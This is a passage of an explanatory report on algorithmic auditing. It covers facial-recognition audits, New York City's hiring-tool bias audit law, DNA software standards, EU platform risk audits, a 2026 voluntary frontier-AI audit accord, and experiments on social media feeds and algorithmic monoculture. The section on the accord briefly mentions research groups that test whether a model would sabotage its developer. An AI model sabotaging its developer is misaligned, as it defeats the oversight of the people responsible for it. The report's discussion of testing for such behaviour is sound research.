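The auditors borrowed a procedure from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately before telling the public. They sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. IBM had a new version ready 66 days after the private warning, and the other two took about six months. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped to name several rivals at once, because no company wanted to be the only one that had not improved.

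Joy Buolamwini led the original audit, so she had an interest in finding that it had worked. The comparison is also limited because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and their products may have improved just as fast from a worse start. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and Amazon's later results are also consistent with audits having an effect. By October 2019, after the second audit had named it, Amazon had almost no gap on this task in the *Saving Face* tests described earlier, while Clarifai, which no audit had named, still had a large one. Those tests used different photographs, so the results are not strictly comparable, but companies twice did much better on this task after auditors had named them.

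The improvement was narrow. In 2019 a US government laboratory tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Even on the original task, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers its system gave with at least 99% confidence, while the outside auditors measured 17%.

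The companies had fixed a fault that the audits measured, but this did not settle whether anyone should use the products. In June 2020, after mass protests over racial justice, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police, at least temporarily. The audits gave campaigners evidence to cite, but saying they caused these decisions would overstate their role.

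### Which audits had consequences

Few audits have had as much effect as *Gender Shades*. Birhane and colleagues examined the effects of audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and governments, and judged that journalists had achieved the most. They credit investigations by ProPublica and The Markup with contributing to a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. They also cite the end of an algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients when allocating donated livers.

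Campaigners and their lawyers came close behind. The American Civil Liberties Union won a court order that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped get the government to abandon algorithms for grading school-leavers and sorting visa applications.

The effect of academic audits was often unclear. Few included specific demands of the company, and only 14% of the abstracts of academic product audits mentioned accountability, while about a third mentioned bias. The effect of consultancies' work was mostly unknown, partly because clients keep the work confidential.

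Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit is more likely to have consequences if the auditors name a target and state what that target should do. They think this matters more than whether the auditors work inside or outside the company, or examine a system before or after launch.

Their review is better evidence of how audits succeed than of how often they do. They picked prominent organisations to study, and an investigation that everyone ignored leaves little trace. In many of the successes, someone other than the auditor had the power to force a change. Idaho, for example, restored people's support because a judge ordered it to.

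### New York City's compulsory audits

Legislators can try to supply the pressure themselves. New York City was the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, through Local Law 144, which the council passed in 2021 and which took effect in July 2023. It covers private employers and city agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. They must:

- hire an independent auditor to examine the tool every year;
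- publish the results on their website, with impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two;
- tell applicants that they use such a tool.

The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or establish whether high scorers do the job better. Applicants can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer usually does not have to offer one.

For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor compares the selection rates of different groups. Many tools instead give each applicant a score. For these, the city's rules define a "scoring rate", which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole pool. The auditor then divides each group's scoring rate by the highest scoring rate among the groups.

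Critics say that this measure misses bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, so the published audit shows perfect equality. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men and 4 are women, then women get interviews a quarter as often as men. The measure can also flag a gap around the middle of the range that never affects whom the employer picks.

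An auditor who used the employer's real pass mark would avoid both mistakes. However, an employer that has contributed its own data may rely on figures pooled from several employers that use the same vendor's tool, and their pass marks may differ. Some of the published reports were identical because they used pooled figures.

The law does not require employers to fix or stop using a tool that gets a bad result. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.30 can comply by publishing that number and keep using the tool. Employers face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to audit, publish or notify. The law's supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with bad results, and employers to fear lawsuits under other laws.

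### Why a missing report proves nothing

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates or offered popular internships. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trained the students to search as a keen job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and checked what they found. The search found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, it found reports from 14 and notices from 12.

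The study's 5% figure cannot be read as a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the employers had to comply. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same product and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the tool meets any of these conditions.

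The 14 employers that published audits may be all of those that used a tool in one of these ways, or only about one in ten of them if half of the 267 employers did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have had the audit done and hidden the result. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of these said that the law did not apply to them.

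Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, which is suspiciously few. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry for a companion study, and some interviewees said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.80. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took its report down after publishing two ratios below 0.80, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

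Hiding a bad result can be rational for an employer. A single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year in penalties, while a discrimination lawsuit based on the employer's own published figures could cost far more. The law therefore puts employers who obey it at greater legal risk than those who stay silent. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the federal guidelines may reduce this risk, since the EEOC is less likely to act on a low ratio, but employers could still face private lawsuits and action under state law. The opinion would also remove one of the consequences that was supposed to make employers care about the result.

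Enforcement has been weak as well. The city department in charge acts on complaints, and applicants who don't know that a tool has scored them can't complain about it. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

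The law has still had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is that employers have to record what their tools do and ask whether they need them. Nobody has to audit the recruiters who replace a tool, and whether applicants benefit depends on how fairly those recruiters treat them.

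### A standard that laboratories could meet without changing

The DNA software standard described earlier suggests that a detailed technical standard can leave as much room for evasion as New York's law, because laboratories can meet it without restricting how they use the software.

The standard dates from 2020, and three of the five audit reports that Jin and colleagues found in a voluntary public collection are older. Only the Maryland State Police, which completed its report in 2024, claims to have complied with the standard. The standard advises laboratories to review their earlier audits and add to them where necessary, but none of the three laboratories with older reports had posted a new one. Maryland's report still had many of the same gaps.

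One gap is that some laboratories tested the software without the errors analysts make. An analyst has to tell the software how many people's DNA is in a sample, and that guess affects the result. In a test by New York City's laboratory, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. The Maryland and Palm Beach laboratories gave the software the true number, which no analyst in a real case would know, so their test conditions were easier than those of a criminal investigation.

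Maryland also reported that the software missed up to 16% of people whose DNA was in a sample and wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of people whose DNA was not. The report says that the software performed "as expected", but it never stated what error rate would be unacceptable, so almost any figure could have met expectations.

This is weak evidence about laboratories in general, because only five reports were available and at least 91 laboratories in the United States use the same software. Jin and colleagues also read each requirement as leniently as its wording allowed, to find the least a laboratory could do to comply, so a stricter assessor might have failed some of the five. But the later reports mostly look like the earlier ones, and they should differ if the standard had changed much.

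Judges who take these audits seriously can use them to exclude evidence. In two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory's own audit had covered. This is much harder for a court to do when the laboratory has set no clear limits.

### Europe's audits of systemic risk

The EU's Digital Services Act attaches more consequences to an audit than New York's law does, and its audits cover much more. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay an independent auditor to check whether they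 have met these and other duties.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to auditing collective effects. A platform has to consider that a recommendation that is harmless for one viewer might distort an election when made to millions. But each platform assesses only its own service. If several platforms together make teenagers anxious, but each does little harm alone, all of their assessments could be accurate without revealing the problem.

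The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform then has a month to explain in a report how it will carry them out or why it won't. The platform must later publish the audit and its response, but may remove confidential information. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a platform that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

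The KPMG staff quoted earlier reported that nearly all of the first 19 audits contained negative conclusions. So the auditors did not simply approve whatever their clients had done, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that paid audits are worthless. But this does not show that the audits made anyone safer. An auditor can fail a platform for an incomplete archive of advertisements, which is fairly easy to check, without learning anything about the platform's effect on elections.

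The Commission's own actions have produced clearer results. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, because TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing whether they might be addictive. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU and, that August, made a binding promise not to bring it back. The duty to assess systemic risks changed what a large company did, but the regulator did not need an auditor to notice that the assessment was missing altogether.

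In December 2025, the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. The violations were a misleading blue tick for paying users, a poor advertising archive, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier, almost a year before platforms published their first audits, so those audits could not have prompted it. They may have helped the Commission's staff since then, but the published reports don't show whether they did.

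### The most advanced developers

American developers of the most capable models have fewer obligations. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required them to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed in September 2025 instead requires large developers to publish their safety plans, disclose how they use outside assessors, and report serious incidents. New York State adopted a similar approach that December with its RAISE Act. Under such laws, a developer that consults no outside assessors must disclose this but may continue without them.

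At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026 after meeting President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The agreement names no auditors and is not legally binding, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

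The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
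| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

Each company writes the standards that its controls should meet, but it can hire its auditor a month before those standards are due. An auditor who starts in January may have nothing to compare the controls with, or may end up helping to write the standards. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

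The accord also leaves open who is qualified to audit. A research group that tests whether a model would sabotage its developer could count as an external auditor, and so could an accounting firm that checks whether managers held the meetings they had promised. The two would answer very different questions, but a company that hired either could say it had hired an auditor. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed in New York also disagreed about who was a legitimate auditor, even though the task there was only to calculate impact ratios.

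Some of the sharpest criticism has come from the audit trade. The headline of Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the agreement's audit provision a "giant loophole". Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance. Another professional auditor argues, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible market would protect the public and keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors would gain from rules that favour established firms, but the second argument is sound despite that interest. A thorough audit costs more and finds more problems than a superficial one, so if the two count equally, a company has reason to buy the superficial one.

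### What would show that a mandate works

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested part of this question in a two-year experiment on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many factories to have private auditors measure their emissions, and the factories used to choose and pay the auditors. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements.

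Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they examined cut their pollution. A compulsory audit can therefore change what organisations do if the auditor does not depend on the client. But Gujarat had a legal limit, and an inspector could check a reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney, whereas Local Law 144 sets no limit and nobody repeats the auditors' calculations.

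Researchers would need to know which employers a law like New York's covers before they could tell whether it works. Wright and colleagues propose that such laws cover every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and that employers file their reports in one public place. A missing report would then be stronger evidence that an employer had not complied. They also propose setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one.

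Better compliance would still not show that employers discriminated less. To test this, researchers could send matched applications to employers before and after the next city adopts such a law, and do the same in a similar city without one. Suppose the gap in callbacks between white and black applicants fell from 2.1 percentage points to 1.5 in the first city, and from 2.1 to 1.6 in the second. Researchers could attribute only about a tenth of a point to the law, even though the gap in the first city fell by more than a quarter.

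This method won't work for the six companies in the White House accord, because there are too few of them and they differ too much. The best available evidence would come from following individual decisions. A company could give its auditor a model with a known fault without disclosing the fault, as some developers already do with their own testers, and publish whether the auditor found it. The auditor could publish each recommendation with the date, what the company did about it, and whether the company had already planned to do it. If an auditor objected to a release and the company delayed it to its own disadvantage, that would be better evidence of influence than any number of completed reports.

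## Can experiments on users reveal effects on a whole society?

To learn whether an audit law reduces discrimination, a researcher can compare a city that has the law with one that doesn't. Finding out whether a social media platform changes a country's politics is harder, because researchers can't observe the same country without the platform. Social scientists have nevertheless run large experiments on feeds, the streams of posts that platforms such as Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) show users. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In an algorithmic feed, software picks and orders the posts for each user. Unlike most audits, many of these experiments measure what happens to people as well as what the software shows them.

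### From exposure to response

A sock-puppet audit can compare the two kinds of feed without involving real users. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) set up 20 automated accounts before the 2022 US midterm elections. Each account first followed one Senate candidate, then added up to 12 accounts a day. In the 18 accounts with complete data, the algorithmic feed moved the mix of posts slightly to the right, whether the account's network leaned left, right or neither. The choice of accounts to follow often had a larger effect than the algorithm.

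Like any sock-puppet audit, this one measured what the feed showed an account, not how it influenced people. The accounts also never liked or shared a post, so they gave the algorithm less to learn from than many real users do.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this last problem by analysing both feeds of 806 real Twitter users, captured at the same moment in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts again gained visibility in the algorithmic feed. But the gain disappeared when the researchers controlled for how the accounts posted, their verification status, and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had replied to them or shared their posts. Agitating posts and Musk's attention were both associated with greater visibility. An auditor who stopped at the first result might have concluded that the algorithm favoured conservatives as such,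 when it may have favoured a style of posting. Neither result shows how the posts affected the people who read them.

*Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) proposes that audits examine both an algorithm's output and how people respond when researchers change what they see. Lam and colleagues tried this on targeted advertising with 244 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. In the first week, the extension recorded the advertisements each person received. In the second week, it replaced them with the advertisements of a randomly assigned partner.

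On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, people's average interest was 3.89 for the advertisements targeted at them and 2.74 for those targeted at their partner. After a week of seeing their partner's advertisements, however, they rated them about 17% more interesting than before. Lam and colleagues suggest that part of the success of targeting comes from repetition, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data. Auditors could not have discovered that possibility by examining the targeting algorithm alone.

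The evidence that people got used to the new advertisements is weaker than the evidence for the initial drop. In the researchers' main statistical model, interest did not change significantly overall between the two weeks, and the 17% rise came from follow-up comparisons. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants almost certainly kept seeing their own advertisements on their phones. This kind of audit is impossible for some systems. Lam and colleagues point out that the reporters who investigated COMPAS could not have asked judges to sentence real defendants with different algorithms.

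### Experiments inside the platforms

When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compares this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the algorithmic feed. It counts how many people in each group saw tweets by legislators from seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 0% means a party's tweets were equally likely to reach users in both groups, and 100% means they were twice as likely to reach users with the algorithmic feed.

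In Canada, the algorithm amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that the algorithm favoured the far left or far right over moderate parties.

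Even an experiment on this scale measured only exposure. It was also subject to interference, in which one person's treatment affects other people's outcomes. People with the chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm and shared, and adding more users would not have fixed this. Huszár and colleagues expected interference to make the two groups look more alike, so their figures probably understated the algorithm's effect.

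During the 2020 US election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments that did measure attitudes. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months, as reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. On Facebook, the new feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut the share of uncivil posts by almost half. Users also spent much less time on both platforms.

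Guess and colleagues found no significant change in participants' political knowledge or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The margin of error for affective polarisation was about 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another), so a substantial effect on the people in the experiment was unlikely.

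Other Meta experiments also detected no effects. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the posts that people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months. None of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance changed measurably. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, removing political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks. They detected no effect on polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates.

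Meta had a large say in the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the project's independence, said Meta had set the agenda, although Iyer reports that Wagner also considered the studies rigorous. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed algorithm, which changed what the comparison group saw. Duskin and colleagues note that one of these temporary changes may explain why the algorithmic feed contained so little untrustworthy content. The results therefore describe Facebook's algorithm during one tense autumn and may not reflect how it normally works.

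### Switching the algorithm on and off

Most users in the Meta experiments had started with an algorithmic feed, so the researchers could only learn the effects of removing it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both adding and removing the algorithm, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each one a feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

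| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points (not significant) |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point (not significant) |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |
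| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

Each figure compares people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A shift of that size would take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off moved people only 0.02 standard deviations, in the same direction, and that estimate is precise enough to rule out a full reversal of 0.12. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation, which agrees with the Meta results.

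Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the result. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. People new to the algorithm came across conservative activists there and began to follow some of them. Those who later returned to a chronological feed would still follow those activists and see their posts. The researchers checked this by looking at the chronological feeds that some participants would have seen after the experiment. The feeds of people they had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, although this comparison includes a few hundred users at most.

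If this is right, the Meta researchers may have removed the algorithm after it had already had its effect. It could also explain why deactivating an account might have effects that changing its feed does not, since deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and had some of them deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, deactivating Facebook appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

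The two groups of X users also differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological one had actively chosen it. They were older, and more of them had been to college. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but a trait that nobody measured, such as a desire for control, could still have contributed. The shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected. The experiment is good evidence that X's algorithm changed some users' opinions in 2023, but much weaker evidence about other platforms or years.

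The experiment also doesn't establish whether the change was wrong. People may change their minds because they read an argument that convinces them, as they might after buying a different newspaper. A user would have a stronger complaint if the platform's owner had secretly adjusted the algorithm to help a candidate, but the measured shift of 0.12 would be the same in both cases.

### How interference hides a collective effect

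Gauthier and colleagues changed the feeds of a few thousand people in a country where millions of others kept theirs. A simple model shows what such an experiment can miss. For a person whose feed changes,

effect = direct part + spillover × share of people switched

The direct effect comes from a person's own feed, and the spillover comes from other people's feeds, for example through what friends say at dinner. Suppose the direct effect is 0.1 and the spillover is 0.9 when everyone is switched. Switching a handful of people changes each of them by about 0.1, while switching everyone changes each person by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, ten times as much.

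A bigger experiment of the same kind would not find the missing 0.9. People who keep their old feed have friends too, so they receive the same spillover, and it cancels out when researchers compare the groups:

| Share of people switched | Change in people switched | Change in people not switched | Difference the experiment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
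| 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Everyone | 1.00 | Nobody left | No comparison possible |

In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) applies this distinction to the dispute over whether social media has harmed teenagers' mental health. Sceptics point to trials in which people who gave up social media felt only slightly better. Felton compares such a trial to persuading one person to stop smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers. The person who quits still breathes everyone else's smoke, so the trial would understate the benefit of everyone stopping.

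A teenager who leaves social media may still look at posts on friends' phones and be affected by friends who have become anxious. She may also be lonelier if her friends now do most of their socialising online. In that case, the trial would measure the benefit of leaving minus the harm of being the only one who left, and that harm would disappear if the whole group left together.

Felton identifies two further gaps between the trials and the claim they are supposed to test. Most trials last one to three weeks, while teenagers use social media for years. Most also measure the effect of quitting, while the dispute is about the effect of joining. For a 16-year-old who started at 14, the relevant comparison is with a 16-year-old who never started, but the typical trial compares her with someone who also started at 14 and has just taken three weeks off. This could matter because in the X experiment,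 the effect of starting was not the reverse of the effect of stopping.

This does not show that the hidden effect is large. Felton is careful not to endorse the claim that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health, and spillovers can work in the opposite direction. Widespread use might pressure companies to remove harmful posts. If the spillover in the model were −0.1, switching everyone would have no effect, but a small experiment would still measure 0.1. The straight-line formula is also a simplification. Teenagers might start meeting in person again only when most of their friends have left a platform, in which case even switching a third of them would reveal little.

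Evidence from outside the experiments can limit how large a hidden effect is plausible. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, so social media could in principle have contributed much more than the small effects measured in the Meta experiments. But the rise began decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it was steepest among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent rise. Interference between users can't account for these patterns, although they provide little evidence about the more recent effects of feeds.

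### Designs that could measure more

Researchers can measure more of the spillover by changing whole communities' use at once. Felton describes a trial in which every pupil at some randomly chosen schools gives up social media, while pupils at other schools keep using it as usual. If pupils were affected only by others at their own school, the difference between the two groups of schools would include the full spillover. If a fifth of the spillover came from friends elsewhere, the trial would measure 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 in the model, which is much closer to 1.0 than 0.1 is.

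Trials that randomize whole schools need far more people than trials that randomize individual pupils, because pupils at one school resemble one another and share the same teachers and local events. With 40 schools of 1,000 pupils each and a correlation of just 0.02 between pupils at the same school, 40,000 pupils would provide about as much information as 1,900 independent ones. Felton also expects many pupils to ignore the instruction to stay off social media. And a school trial can't capture changes in national institutions, such as newspapers printing more bad news because it spreads well online, because those changes would reach every school in the study.

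Because adult users of a platform don't come in ready-made groups like schools, researchers can form clusters of closely connected users and give everyone in a cluster the same feed. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) proposes such clustering to contain spillovers. But usually only the platform has the data on who is connected to whom and the power to change all those feeds.

Open platforms could reduce companies' control over such experiments. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* how outsiders can experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed, an app or a moderation service for it. A researcher could offer volunteers a new feed and study them on a live network without the company's permission. By comparison, a browser extension changes only what one person sees on one device, and platforms rarely agree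 to partnerships like Meta's.

Bluesky's openness does not by itself remove interference. If researchers gave a new feed to scattered volunteers, they would still measure only its direct effect. To measure indirect effects too, they would have to recruit most of a community, such as the members of a club or the journalists who cover one parliament, and such groups may not behave like the general public. Bluesky's users have also chosen a small alternative to the dominant platforms. Condom-Tibau and colleagues add that researchers would control only part of the system and would have to keep up with its changing technology.

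Simulation is the cheapest way to estimate the effect of changing the feed for every user. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, built a model of the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model determines which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, and the other determines whether the user shares them. The researchers then varied the proportion of simulated users who had a chronological feed.

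The simulations measured segregation, which here means how far politicians and news outlets divide into groups with separate audiences. Segregation fell in every simulation when all users had the chronological feed, and in 86% of simulations when only 10% of users had it. An experiment that compared individual users' attitudes could not have detected this, because segregation is a property of the whole debate. The result suggests that the Meta experiments could have missed a change in how people's attention was organised, even if nobody's opinions changed.

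The simulation's monthly figures for segregation tracked the real ones moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61, but were generally too high. More seriously, simulated users share posts only from politicians and outlets they had already shared the month before, so they can drop a source but never discover a new one. Gauthier and colleagues think X's algorithm changed people's opinions by helping them discover new sources, so the simulation leaves out the mechanism with the best experimental support. It also doesn't model opinions, so it can't show whether less segregation would make anyone more moderate.

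### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would randomise twice. A platform would first randomly assign each of several hundred communities a share of users to switch, such as none, half or nearly all, and then randomly choose which users to switch within each community. Comparing switched and unswitched people in the same community would measure the direct effect. Comparing unswitched people across communities with different shares would measure the spillover, because their own feeds would all be the same. In the model, unswitched people in a half-switched community would move by 0.45, while people in a community where nobody switched would not move.

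If the unswitched people had similar outcomes everywhere, the Meta experiments would be much stronger evidence that feeds had little effect on polarisation in 2020. If their outcomes differed as much as in the model, nobody could still cite small experiments as proof that feeds are harmless. The trial would need to run for at least a year and include people who had just joined, since both the X experiment and Felton's argument suggest that the first exposure may matter most. The platform would also need to record every change to its algorithm, so that researchers would at least know about any repeat of Facebook's 63 emergency changes.

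Only a platform could run this trial on its own network, and it has little reason to look for evidence that it harms society. A regulator could demand the trial as part of a platform's duty to assess systemic risks, but would first have to deal with the problem of consent. The trial measures spillover through the people in a community who keep their old feed, and the experiment on their neighbours would affect them whether or not they had agreed to it. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that platforms already run large experiments without disclosing them, but that is a poor justification for a public authority to do the same.

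The community trial still could not measure effects that work through a whole country's newspapers and political parties, because those effects would reach every community in the trial. Felton recommends combining several imperfect kinds of evidence, as researchers did to show that smoking causes lung cancer. For feeds, researchers could check whether polarisation rose faster in countries that adopted a platform earlier, and whether the size of the difference fits the spillover measured in the community trial.

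## Do shared algorithms cause harm that no single audit would find?

Feeds can affect a whole society because users influence one another. A shared hiring or lending algorithm could affect many people who never meet, because many organisations judge them in the same way. In the earlier example, three lenders using one algorithm all rejected the same 10,000 people, but each lender's own audit looked normal. Critics of algorithmic monoculture argue that it leads organisations to make worse decisions and, separately, that it denies some people access to jobs or credit altogether.

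### How a better algorithm can produce worse hires

The first charge rests on a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the applicants or use a vendor's algorithm. Recruiters at the two firms make mistakes independently, while the vendor supplies the same ranking to both. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

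Suppose there are three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. Either firm's recruiters rank the outstanding one first 50% of the time, and otherwise are equally likely to rank her second or third. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time.

1. **Both firms use their own recruiters.** The first firm hires her 50% of the time. If it hires an ordinary applicant instead, the second firm can still correct the mistake. It will hire her if its recruiters ranked her first, or if they ranked her second behind the person who has just gone, which together happens 62.5% of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires her is 50% + (50% × 62.5%), or 81.25%.
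2. **Both firms use the algorithm.** They hire the top two people on a single list, so she gets a job only if the algorithm ranked her first or second. The chance of that is 60% + 20%, or 80%.

Each firm still has a good reason to choose the algorithm. The table shows one firm's own chance of hiring her:

| | The other firm uses its recruiters | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiters | 40.6% | 37.5% |
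| This firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40.0% chance instead of 40.6%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm would have this effect. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow every driver down. It also implies that a committee filling two posts may do better if it meets again to re-rank the remaining applicants than if it hires its original runner-up.

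The proof shows that this loss is possible, not that it is common or large. In the example, an algorithm that put the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time would raise the joint chance of hiring her to 85%, well above what the recruiters achieved. But an auditor who compared the 60% algorithm with either firm's recruiters would correctly report that it was more accurate, and would not detect that the two firms would do worse together if both used it.

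### Why rejection everywhere differs from rejection once

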